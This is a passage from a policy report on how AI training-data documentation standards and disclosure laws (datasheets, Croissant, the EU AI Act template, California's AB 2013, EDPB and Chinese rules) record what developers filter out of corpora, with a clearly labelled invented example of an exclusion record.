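*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) is based on a practice in electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. It lists questions for a dataset's creators, from why they made it to who will maintain it. Data Statements serve a similar purpose for language data. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set out the third version, which has 17 elements, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*.

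Data Cards are structured summaries for readers with different levels of expertise. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson developed them with 12 teams at a large technology company (*Data Cards*, 2022), and Google Research's *Labs* page offers a template. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) presents a label modeled on those on food packaging. Users select an intended use and see alerts about known problems with the data for that use.

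The industry consortium MLCommons maintains Croissant, a format that lets software read a dataset's documentation. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) defines version 1.1, and its *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) defines an extension that adds fields for responsible AI (RAI) matters such as bias and limitations.

Provenance standards deal with where data came from. Jotup's *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards* lists eight proposed by the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies. The standards organisation OASIS (2025) then announced a committee to develop them further, and its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) presented a draft in May. The Data Provenance Initiative, the research group behind *Consent in Crisis*, traced the history of more than 1,800 text datasets itself, as MIT's *Data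 Provenance for AI* describes, rather than asking creators to fill in a form.

| Standard | Fields that can cover removed content |
|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets | Any cleaning, with "removal of instances" as an example. Whether the creators saved the raw data and released the cleaning software. Why a sample is unrepresentative, for example "because instances were withheld or unavailable". |
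| Data Statements, version 3 | Elements on curation rationale, preprocessing and limitations. No element is devoted to removed text. |
| Data Cards | For each source: "Summarize data exclusion criteria here". Also "Data fields that were collected but are excluded from the dataset", and the number of data points removed in an update. |
| Dataset Nutrition Label, second generation | Questions on composition, provenance and collection, many of them from Datasheets. Alerts could warn of a gap that the label's maker knows about. |
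| Croissant 1.1 | Activities that changed the data, such as filtering, with the person or program responsible and the time. |
| Croissant RAI 1.0 | Preparation steps, "e.g. filtering out incomplete entries". Missing data, biases and limitations. |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Source, legal rights, privacy, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and lineage. A removal could appear under lineage, but none of the eight is specifically about removals. |
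| Data Provenance Initiative audit | Licences, sources, creators, dates, languages, topics and similar facts about the data in each dataset. |

### Where the forms fall short

Creators who honestly fill in a datasheet or a Data Card have to mention that they removed something. Two lesser-known templates call for more detail. The template for GEM, a text generation benchmark, includes instructions to describe the filtering criteria and to "List any key words or search terms used". The AI Alliance template includes filtering methods in a required field, with an acknowledgment that authors may not want to reveal proprietary ones.

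Thresholds are easier to leave out because Datasheets has no question, and Croissant RAI has no field, specifically for them. A careful developer would report them among the criteria, but one who wrote only "we removed low-quality text" would also have completed the entry.

Few of the forms include a question about rejected alternatives. The 2018 version of Data Statements, which *Natural Language Processing* quotes, included the question "what were the goals in selecting texts", which also applied to any later sub-selection. That covers the reasons for a filter but not the filters that were rejected. GEM has a question about the reasons for the major choices, and the Data Cards template has a space for trade-offs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is more explicit, but about a different kind of cleaning. It recommends that a datasheet explain why the developers filled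 the gaps in a table with the most common value and why they did not delete the incomplete entries, so that the next user does not have to work out the reasons.

The forms are better at recording who was responsible. Datasheets asks who created the dataset and how to contact its owner, and Data Statements and Data Cards ask for names and roles. In the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, users state "who or what performed the work" for each major activity, including filtering. But the person who ran a filter may not have had the authority to approve it. If Surge AI had filled in such a form for its list of banned websites, readers would have seen Surge's name but not whether anyone at Anthropic had agreed to the list.

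Error rates are the clearest gap. Datasheets asks about errors "in the dataset", meaning the data that was kept. Neither its questions nor the Croissant RAI fields cover the share of removals that were wrong. The Datasheets question about information missing from individual records is also confusing, because it excludes "intentionally removed information" but gives redacted text as an example of what to report.

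Neither form includes a question about how someone can appeal a removal. The closest is a question in Datasheets about whether outsiders can contribute to the dataset and whether anyone will check their contributions. If a dataset took contributions, our clinic could submit its page again, but nobody would have to give it a reasoned answer. Datasheets does slightly more for people whose data stayed in, because it asks whether those who gave consent can later revoke it.

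The provenance standards are the least useful for recording exclusions. According to IAPP's *Leading corporations proposed data provenance standards*, they help organisations identify the origins of data they possess. An organisation may no longer possess the data it filtered out.

Good questions are also of little use if nobody has to answer them. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) made a minimum set of the Croissant RAI fields compulsory for dataset papers, and reviewers see a flag if the fields are missing. Elsewhere, Croissant metadata is common but may lack detail. The ODI, a British institute for open data, counts over 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on the hosting site Hugging Face. However, hosting sites can generate the metadata from existing documentation, and if that documentation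 doesn't mention filtering, the metadata won't either.

### What open corpora disclose

*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), which grew out of a meeting of people who build or study open corpora, notes that AI companies used to be more open about training data. It gives Google's T5, which was trained on C4, as an example. Even then, the openness did not cover the material removed from C4, which Dodge and colleagues had to reconstruct.

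More recent developers disclose more, but what they disclose varies. The FineWeb team published the prompt for its educational filter and the results of trials with other thresholds. It also gave figures for a punctuation rule it rejected, so readers can compare that rule with the one it chose. The Olmo 3 team published counts for each stage of its pipeline, but one count combines an address blocklist, several quality rules and a language filter.

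*FLUX* has a more detailed removal log, covering 10,000 archive files from one Common Crawl snapshot. The language filter removed 156 million documents, which contained 81 percent of all tokens. The log distinguishes filters, which drop whole documents, from "modifiers", which cut text out of documents that stay. One modifier removed 73 million tokens, which a log that counted only documents would not have included.

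The percentages in the same log can't all be compared directly. The log lists the domain blocklist's 16.8 million tokens as 0.26 percent, but they are only 0.004 percent of the 425 billion tokens that entered the pipeline. The rows for web addresses seem to use a total of about 6.5 billion tokens, while the rows for language and quality use the full 425 billion. Readers can correct for this because the log also gives the token counts. If a developer had published only the percentages, the blocklist's share would have looked about 65 times as large as it was.

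Developers who build an openly licensed corpus exclude text based on its licence. *Towards Best Practices* discusses several such projects, including EleutherAI's Common Pile. When the Data Provenance Initiative checked popular hosting sites, it found that more than 68 percent of licences were missing and that error rates exceeded 50 percent. A developer who trusts the sites' licence labels will exclude some text whose owners were happy to share it and keep some whose owners were not. Developers should therefore record whether anyone checked the licence at its source.

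### Better habits from small datasets

Researchers with small datasets often explain exclusions more fully. In *RexDrug* (2026), a study on extracting drug combinations from medical text, researchers excluded 264 of 1,362 training examples after three rounds of review and assigned each exclusion a main cause by hand. In 223 cases, the written reasoning referred to the answer supplied with the example or worked backwards from it. The paper also reports exclusion rates by category, which were 29.2 percent for examples about negative effects and about 18 percent for each of the other three categories. It warns that the training set may therefore contain too little reasoning about negative effects.

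*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tests how well AI judges check clinical notes, lists its exclusions in a three-column table showing what was excluded, how many and why. The table also covers partial exclusions, such as 14 patient encounters that stay in the benchmark but are left out of certain analyses because they overlap with another test. *BioPRM* (2026), on checking laboratory instructions, puts a date in the name of its filtered dataset and keeps links from each retained or excluded example to the original data.

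Medical reviewers have a standard called PRISMA for reporting how they chose their studies. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) follows it in a survey of papers that used Perspective, the toxicity scorer:

| Stage | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Records found | – | 768 |
| Duplicates (216) and automatic exclusions (51) | 267 | 501 |
| Rejected on title or abstract | 47 | 454 |
| Full text not retrieved | 57 | 397 |
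| Did not use Perspective | 168 | 229 |

The researchers then added 12 papers they had found by another route. The table accounts for every record and distinguishes papers they could not obtain from papers they read and rejected. A web corpus needs the same distinction, because the remedy for a page that the crawler failed to fetch differs from the remedy for one that a filter removed. Nobody can assign causes to 156 million documents by hand, but software can log which rules each one failed, and people can read a sample.

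### An exclusion record

A practical exclusion record covers one rule, so a pipeline with twelve filters would have twelve records and one summary table like the one above. The purpose field describes both what the filter should remove and what it should not.

The authority field names whoever approved the rule, who may not be the engineer who wrote it. The alternatives should include having no filter. If nobody measured something, the writer should note that in the record. Participants in studies by Pushkarna and colleagues said that "known unknowns" mattered as much to their decisions as known facts. McMillan-Major and Bender also advise writers to state what information is missing.

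Here is a completed record for an imaginary filter. Every name, date and number in it is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule and version | Adult word list, version 2.3, in use since 14 March 2026. Removes any English page that contains at least three different words from a list of 312. Runs after deduplication and before the quality classifier. |
| Purpose | To remove pornography. Health advice, news, dictionaries and fiction with some sexual language should stay. |
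| Authority | The web data team proposed the rule. The head of training data approved it on 12 March 2026. Two sexual health charities commented on the list, and the team deleted 19 words as a result. |
| Evidence | A trial on one million pages. Two reviewers read 300 of those that the rule removed. |
| Alternatives rejected | Removing pages with a single listed word: would have removed 11 million pages, and reviewers judged 58% of a sample wrong. A trained classifier: more accurate, but would have missed the deadline by two weeks. No filter: the trial model produced too much sexual text. |
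| Amount removed | 4.0 million of 200 million documents (2.0%), with 6.3 billion of 180 billion tokens (3.5%). Later filters would have removed 1.5 million of these documents anyway. |
| Measured errors | Wrongly removed: 72 of 400 randomly chosen removals, or 18% (likely range 14–22%), which is 570,000 to 870,000 pages. Wrongly kept: at least 350,000 to 550,000 pages. A second classifier flagged 1.5 million kept pages, and 60 of the 200 that reviewers read were pornography. |
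| Groups affected | Sexual health: 99,000 of 900,000 pages removed (11%), and 140 of the 200 that reviewers read were wrong (70%). Pages mentioning "gay" or "lesbian": 6% removed, errors not measured. Dialects: not measured. |
| Effect on the model | Three one-billion-parameter models with the filter and three without. Sexual text fell from 2.9% to 1.1% of outputs. Scores on health questions were 0.8 points lower, give or take 1.5, so the test shows no clear effect. Not tested after post-training or on larger models. |
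| Review date and contact | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the list changes. The exclusions officer, by name, with an email address. |

The clinic could learn from this record that the rule removes sexual health pages at more than five times the overall rate, and that most of those removals are mistakes. It could reasonably ask the developer to exempt health pages. The exemption would bring back about 69,000 wrongly removed pages, but also about 30,000 that the rule had correctly removed. It would fix only about a tenth of all wrongful removals, so the developer would still have to look for the rest.

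Someone with the opposite complaint could point out that hundreds of thousands of pornographic pages got through. Both might ask about the trained classifier, which the team rejected because of a deadline that has since passed. The record wouldn't settle either complaint, but both sides would be arguing about the same rule and numbers.

A developer could publish the record in Croissant's format, which already has fields for the activity, the person responsible and the time. The examples in the specification have no entries for thresholds or error rates, but MLCommons invites extensions. Gebru and colleagues warn that creators will probably write datasheets only if the work fits into what they already do, and the same is probably true of exclusion records.

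### Storage, lawyers and hazardous material

A complete log can fit on a single hard drive because it need not contain any text. If it stores 16 bytes to identify each page and 4 bytes of yes-or-no flags, enough for 32 rules, a log of the 252.6 billion pages that the Olmo 3 developers started with would take about 5 terabytes. By comparison, the text of the 240-trillion-token pool behind DCLM-Baseline would take almost a petabyte at roughly four bytes a token, or nearly 200 times as much. A developer who uses Common Crawl can often avoid storing the text by recording where each page is in the public archive, provided that the archive keeps the page.

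Staff time is probably the larger expense. The 400 random removals in the example would take reviewers about 27 hours, and the health pages would take more. Gebru and colleagues accept that documentation always takes time, but note that it may save creators some of the time they spend answering individual questions.

They also acknowledge that a datasheet can expose an organisation to legal risk or accidentally reveal proprietary information. When they tested their questions on product teams, the teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics if these were in a separate section. The researchers therefore spread them through the form and, after lawyers had commented, replaced questions about legal compliance with questions of fact. An exclusion record can follow the same approach. An engineer can write "We removed 1,158 news sites on 3 May" without having to judge whether the organisation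 complied with copyright law, which is a question for a lawyer. The fact may still help someone sue, and a developer facing copyright claims may decide that it is safer to disclose nothing.

Keeping the removed text can also defeat the purpose of removing it. If a filter took out medical details about named patients, an archive of its removals would gather those details in one place. For private information, the developer should keep the rule, the counts and the reviewers' verdicts, but delete the text once the audit is finished. A later auditor then can't repeat the check, but the patients' interest in deletion should normally take priority.

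Publishing a list of pages removed because they explain how to make a weapon would help malicious readers find those pages. Pushkarna and colleagues caution that excessive transparency can leave a system open to hostile actors, and spammers could also use a published word list to get past the filter. A developer can partly resolve this conflict between transparency and safety by publishing the purpose, counts and error rates but not the addresses, which an outside reviewer with restricted access can then inspect. McMillan-Major and Bender similarly recommend writing the documentation for sensitive datasets so that it can be public even when the data cannot. Only the hazardous list should be secret, since a developer has much less reason to hide which cookery sites failed a punctuation rule.

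### Records tidied up afterwards

A complete record can still mislead. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that developers build datasets through improvised and repeated decisions, then document them as a "clean, linear narrative". Readers cannot tell that anyone could have decided differently, which makes the decisions harder to contest.

The imaginary word-list team could have written afterwards that it "required three listed words to balance coverage and accuracy". That sentence is true. But suppose the team had kept a log, also invented:

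| Date | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 20 February | One-word rule removes 11 million pages. Leaves us short of the planned corpus size. |
| 27 February | Reviewers: 58% of a sample of those removals wrong. Trying two, three and five words. |
| 3 March | Classifier beats all of them in the trial but needs five weeks. We have three. |
| 12 March | Three-word rule approved. Revisit the classifier for the next release. |

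The log shows that the team first doubted the one-word rule because it wanted a bigger corpus, and that it knew of a more accurate method when it approved the three-word rule. Neither reason is shameful. *The Pile* openly reports that its filter setting was chosen because it gave a corpus of the desired size. But a reader who sees only "balance" would not know to ask whether the next release will have the classifier.

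Records are tidy partly because people forget. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend starting the documentation before collecting any data, because it takes more time and effort once the dataset has been released and people have forgotten their reasons. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) says data statements written later are still worth having but lose information unless someone kept strict records. The final code doesn't fill this gap, because it contains the three-word rule but not necessarily the versions the team tried and dropped.

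A log also makes it harder to choose a standard after seeing the results. Xin had set a target in advance and so had to report that the similarity filters missed it. A team that measures an 82 percent success rate before writing down its target will be tempted to call 80 percent acceptable, and may sincerely believe it.

MLCommons wants software to record as much of a dataset's history as possible, whereas Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because writing them by hand makes people reflect. For exclusions, software should record the version, the time, the counts and the rules that each page failed, because people do this slowly and make mistakes. The people who chose the rule should write down the reason and the rejected options, because the software has no access to either. Pushkarna and colleagues similarly advise giving each field to the person best placed to fill it in.

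Even a log kept as decisions are made can be incomplete or dishonest. Staff who expect a lawyer or a journalist to read it may make the real decision in conversation and record a safer reason. A developer can also alter old entries undetected, unless an outsider holds a dated copy or a cryptographic fingerprint of them. If a dataset already exists, its developer may only be able to reconstruct the record, and should then label it as a reconstruction and list the code, emails and memories it is based on.

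McMillan-Major and Bender suggest finding gaps by having someone from outside the project interview a team member, using each element of the form as a question. They intend this for improving a draft, but an interview in the week of a decision could also capture reasons that nobody had thought to write down.

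## What disclosure laws require and leave out

Datasheets and interviews of that kind are voluntary, but some jurisdictions require summaries of training data. The European Union has required them for new general-purpose models since August 2025, and California has required them for generative AI systems since January 2026. Both laws deal mainly with the data a model learned from, so a developer can comply without revealing what share of pages its quality filter removed or how many of those removals were mistakes.

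### The EU template

Under the AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, even if the model is free and open. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish the summary.

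A reader looking for exclusions would probably turn first to section 3.2 of the form, on illegal content, where the provider describes in general terms measures such as "blacklists, keywords, and model-based classifiers". Under the instructions, these measures "do not include data selection practices", such as those meant to make the model more capable. Quality classifiers serve that purpose, so section 3.2 does not cover them.

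Filters against lawful content are in a similar position. Much pornography and offensive language is legal in the EU, and a developer could reasonably treat a word list used to filter it out as a selection practice. Section 3.2 would not clearly have required C4's creators to mention their word list.

Section 2.1, on public datasets, goes a little further. A provider that used only part of a large public dataset must indicate "the general approach to selecting those parts". Section 2.3, on pages that the provider's own crawler collected, contains no such instruction. If two developers drop our clinic's page with the same quality classifier at the same score, the one that relied on Common Crawl has to describe its approach, but the one large enough to crawl the web itself doesn't.

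A developer that filters a dataset strictly enough can avoid having to describe the filtering. A dataset counts as large if, after filtering, it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its kind used in training. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens from public datasets, so that the cut-off is 300 billion. If 400 billion tokens of a corpus remain after filtering, the developer must name the corpus and outline the selection, but if only 250 billion remain, a general description of the content is enough. The Commission forbids providers to split a dataset to get under the limit, but the form has no similar rule about filtering. Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* objected to a size threshold in an early draft because people cannot easily exercise their rights over data that is not listed by name.

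The other figures are too coarse to reveal a filter. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Raising FineWeb-Edu's threshold from 2 to 3, for instance, discards about 4 trillion tokens but leaves the corpus in the same size range.

The provider must also list the top 10 percent of the web domains it scraped and used, ranked by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A clinic that isn't on the list may have been filtered out, or its site may just be small. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightholders, on request, whether they used content from a particular domain. The clinic presumably owns the copyright in its advice, so it could ask, but the provider may decline to answer, and a "no" would not include a reason.

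In Section 3.1, providers describe how they respected opt-outs "before and during data collection", including which protocols they honour. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that developers need not disclose how they filtered reserved works out of scraped material. A publisher can learn that a company honours robots.txt, but not whether the company removed copies of the publisher's articles scraped from other sites, where much of the text survived in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

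### Three limits in the explanatory notice

Under paragraph 13 of the notice that accompanies the form, the mandatory sections need not cover data that a model only looks up while answering, unless the model also learns from it. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that such data may strongly influence the output, and invites providers to describe it voluntarily. An assistant's operator can therefore remove every page about contraception from the retrieval index without changing the summary.

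Paragraph 18 protects trade secrets, among them "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". The Commission presents this as a balance, requiring details only where people need them to exercise rights under EU law. Copyright holders have such rights, but the clinic has no right to a place in a training corpus, so on this reasoning it has no claim to know the threshold that kept it out. Yet under the same notice, the summary is also meant to help companies that build on a model assess how diverse its data is. They can hardly do that without knowing what the filters removed. A summary would have listed C4 simply as English text, and readers could not have told from that entry how unevenly its word list treated dialects.

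The third limit is that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may verify whether a provider filled in the form correctly, but without "a work-by-work assessment" of whether the provider used specific content. Under this provision, the Office can't be made to check for a novelist who suspects that her book stayed in the training data, or for a clinic that suspects its page was dropped.

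A gap can also arise when one developer builds on another's model. The second developer reports only the data it added and refers readers to the original developer's summary for the rest. If that summary does not exist, outsiders cannot see how the text behind most of the model's knowledge was selected.

Regulators can get more than the public. Annex XI of the AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers must keep and give to the AI Office on request. It includes how they obtained and selected the data and their "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)", which covers quality filters. Providers of free, open models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, and the Office must keep what it receives confidential. The annex doesn't mention error rates either, but an official who wanted a filter's error rate would at least know which filter to ask about.

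### Five summaries and 242 metrics

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) is the first systematic assessment of these summaries. The researchers divided the form into small pieces and wrote 242 metrics. Most check one piece of information, so the provider's name and contact address have separate metrics. An evaluator scored each metric 1, 0.5 or 0, with more weight for important fields. The researchers averaged the results into a transparency score, for whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, for whether readers can find and understand it.

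In January 2026 the researchers searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They found four from smaller developers, and one Microsoft document that resembled the form but was not presented as one.

| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash, Poland) | 88.0% | 71.1% |
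| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft scored low because it left out sections and gave evasive answers. In a field about whether it had trained on certain data, the company wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

A high score can overstate a developer's openness. Bria trained only on licensed data, for which the form requires very little, so it earned full marks in several sections with short answers. Two people did the scoring, but one checked the other's work instead of scoring independently, which may be why they recorded no disagreements. The metrics also cover only what the form asks for. Apertus and Bria scored 100 percent on data processing, the section on opt-outs and illegal content, but that section excludes quality filters, so a developer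 can get full marks without mentioning them.

Two of the five show how information about training data can be lost when one model is built from another. SpeakLeash describes Bielik as a fine-tuned version of a model from Mistral, which had not published a summary, and Hugging Face gave no details of the earlier model it used to make SmolLM3. Hugging Face's omission may be lawful, because the earlier model may have come out before the duty began. By January, that excuse was weaker for the large companies. Blankvoort and colleagues note that many had released updated models since August 2025, and that Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv they were still working out what the rules required.

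### Since enforcement began

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now order corrections and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

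The Commission picked these companies for different reasons. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers who had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some makers of the most advanced models also had to explain their cybersecurity and how they monitor released models. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine for not replying.

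Of the six large developers that previously lacked a summary, OpenAI has now published one for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has published its *Training Data Summary*. But Euractiv reported in August that many developers had provided only cursory information or none. Virkkunen's list of subjects does not include quality filters, and in November the Commission was also occupied with questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Office has also opened tools for complaints and for whistleblowers, and an engineer who knows that a summary misdescribes a filter could use the whistleblower tool.

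### California's clause on cleaning

California's AB 2013 is broader than the EU form in what it requires developers to disclose about changes to their datasets. It requires a "high-level summary" of training datasets on twelve topics, including whether there was "any cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets by the developer". The summary must also give the "intended purpose of those efforts" in relation to the AI system. The clause has no exception for data selection, so a developer that filtered its dataset with a quality classifier has modified it and must state the purpose.

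A developer could arguably satisfy the clause by giving its purpose as "We filtered the data to improve quality," without defining quality, stating a threshold or counting the removals. The clause also covers only what the developer itself did. A company that trained on FineWeb-Edu without altering it could answer that it had done no cleaning, even though Hugging Face had already discarded more than 90 percent of FineWeb to create it.

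| Exclusion | EU public summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for child abuse images or terrorist content | General description | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why |
| Quality classifier | Not under illegal content. General approach if it selected part of a large public dataset | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why |
| Publisher's opt-out | Measures and protocols before and during collection | No topic of its own |
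| Page missing from a retrieval index | Voluntary | Outside the law, which covers training data |
| Share of removals that were wrong | No field | No topic |

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones, and covers systems released since January 2022. It sets no penalties of its own (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition, and the state's justice department has requested money to do so.

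Several large developers have complied by describing their data in broad terms. OpenAI sorts its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It describes its systems together, so a reader cannot connect a source or a filter to one model. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, uses similarly broad categories. The most specific passages on exclusion in Anthropic's summary concern its crawler. Orr notes that copyright holders cannot tell from OpenAI's disclosure whether their work is in the data, and that such statements do not help anyone judge which groups of people the data might disadvantage.

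### The case against the California law

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Its argument has three parts. The company says that the state is compelling it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. It says that the law is too vague for anyone to know what will satisfy it. And it says that forcing it to give up trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

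The trade-secret argument matters most for this report's subject. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* quotes xAI's complaint, which says that developers curate their datasets to gain an advantage over competitors and that "these datasets are valuable precisely because they are not public". Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that the company objects to revealing the sources, size and data types of its datasets, and how they serve its purposes. In its appeal, xAI adds that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

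California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, like other disclosures states may require of businesses, and that they help people compare systems and trace where biases may come from. Its lawyers say that a high-level description reveals no trade secret and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against governments, supports the state. In a brief described on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems and that transparency laws can break that control.

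On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which governments may regulate more freely, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end. By 28 November the court had not published a decision. The appeal will settle only whether the law stays in force for xAI during the lawsuit, because the lower court has yet to decide the constitutional questions.

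The strongest arguments on both sides limit what anyone can learn about filters. California defends the law by stressing that it requires little detail. If the state required companies to disclose thresholds and classifier prompts, that defence would weaken and xAI's claim about secrets would become much stronger. xAI's own published disclosure suggests that a company can comply without revealing much, which helps California. It also suggests that the public learns very little from such a summary, which helps those who doubt the law is worth having.

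According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad win for xAI under the strictest First Amendment test could put nearly any disclosure law at risk, not just those covering training data. That would probably include any future law requiring companies to disclose their filters' error rates.

### European guidance on what to exclude

Data protection law pushes developers to remove more data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted a draft of *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) on 7 July. The text may still change following a consultation that closed on 30 October. The draft applies to private organisations that scrape personal data to train generative AI or reuse a dataset someone else has scraped.

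The starting point is data minimisation, the rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs. Before collecting data, the developer should set precise criteria, filter out certain categories of data, and skip websites that "structurally contain" certain types of data or clearly oppose scraping. Afterwards, it could apply filters that recognise personal details by their format. The law firm Reed Smith gives social security numbers as an example in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*.

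These exclusions also help a developer justify scraping. Many companies rely on "legitimate interest", which requires them to weigh their purposes against the rights of the people whose data they take. Leaving out sensitive sources by default makes scraping easier to defend under that test. In Reed Smith's reading, ignoring robots.txt makes it harder, so an opt-out file that publishers mostly use for copyright can now also affect whether scraping complies with privacy law.

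The GDPR prohibits processing data about a person's health, with some exceptions, so a developer has an obvious reason to exclude a forum where patients describe their diagnoses. A clinic's general advice on contraception contains no patient data, but a developer that excludes all "health sites" would drop it too. The clinic could not use the GDPR to get its pages included, because the regulation protects people whose data an organisation holds and gives nobody a right to have their data collected.

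The EDPB also recommends scraping from reliable sources to keep personal data accurate. Although this looks like a privacy rule, it requires someone to judge the quality of sources, and a developer might cite it to justify a list of approved sites that it wanted for other reasons. An exclusion record should therefore distinguish material the developer removed to protect people from material it removed to improve the model.

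Under the draft, developers who cannot realistically inform everyone whose data they scraped would have to publish detailed privacy information instead, including details of their crawler, and should list their sources, according to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*. That list could be fuller than the top tenth of domains in the EU template, but it too would describe only what the developer collected.

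Compliance is harder than the guidance may suggest. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the regulators with admitting that a developer may not know what it has collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn personal data, but criticizes them for not always adjusting their requirements to match. The EDPB considers that an earlier ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, *GC and Others*, may help a developer that collects sensitive data only incidentally and has taken measures to prevent this. To rely on that ruling, a developer would want evidence that its filters work, and therefore a count of what they missed.

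### China's pass marks

China goes further by setting numerical thresholds, some carried forward from a 2024 technical document, in its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but providers need to take it seriously because authorities assess public AI services before registering them.

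A provider checks a random sample from a source before collecting data from it, and should not collect if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful. It repeats the check after collection. The whole training corpus then has to pass two further tests.

| Test of the corpus | Sample | Share that must pass |
|---|---|---|
| People read the items | At least 4,000, drawn at random | 96% |
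| Software checks them with keywords and classifiers | At least 10% of the corpus | 98% |

Neither the EU nor California requires anything like the human test, which is statistically sound. The test allows 160 of 4,000 items to fail, a rate of 4 percent with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. A corpus in which 5 percent of the items were unacceptable would pass about twice in a thousand attempts. Reading the items at two minutes each would take about 133 hours, which any company that can train a large model can afford.

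The readers look for obscenity and discrimination, but also for content that incites subversion of state power or harms the country's image. A critical history of the Communist Party could fail the test while a false but patriotic one passed. Anyone can at least read the standard's list of categories, whereas a quality classifier may favor some subjects over others in ways that surprise even its developers.

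The numbers also measure only how much unacceptable material remains, not how much acceptable material was removed. A provider whose corpus falls short can raise its pass rate by removing anything doubtful, and no threshold limits how many acceptable documents it removes in the process. The standard does limit wrongful refusals in a model's answers: a service should refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of test questions that it ought to answer. It has no equivalent limit for training data. A regulator could require people to read 4,000 removed items as well and report how many should have stayed.

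### Whether disclosure changes anything

Critics of the American and European laws doubt that more detailed summaries would help much. Orr argues that a list of contents gives little insight into why a developer chose them and no means of contesting the choice. For example, outsiders do not know how the large developers determine which pages their crawlers fetch first. Orr uses the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's phrase "transparency theater" to describe disclosure that satisfies a rule without making anyone accountable.

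*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) makes a similar complaint about safety testing. Companies decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, but the law does not require them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling companies how to make them. The idea extends easily to filters, where a developer would have to state that it chose a threshold of 3 over 2 but would be free to use either.

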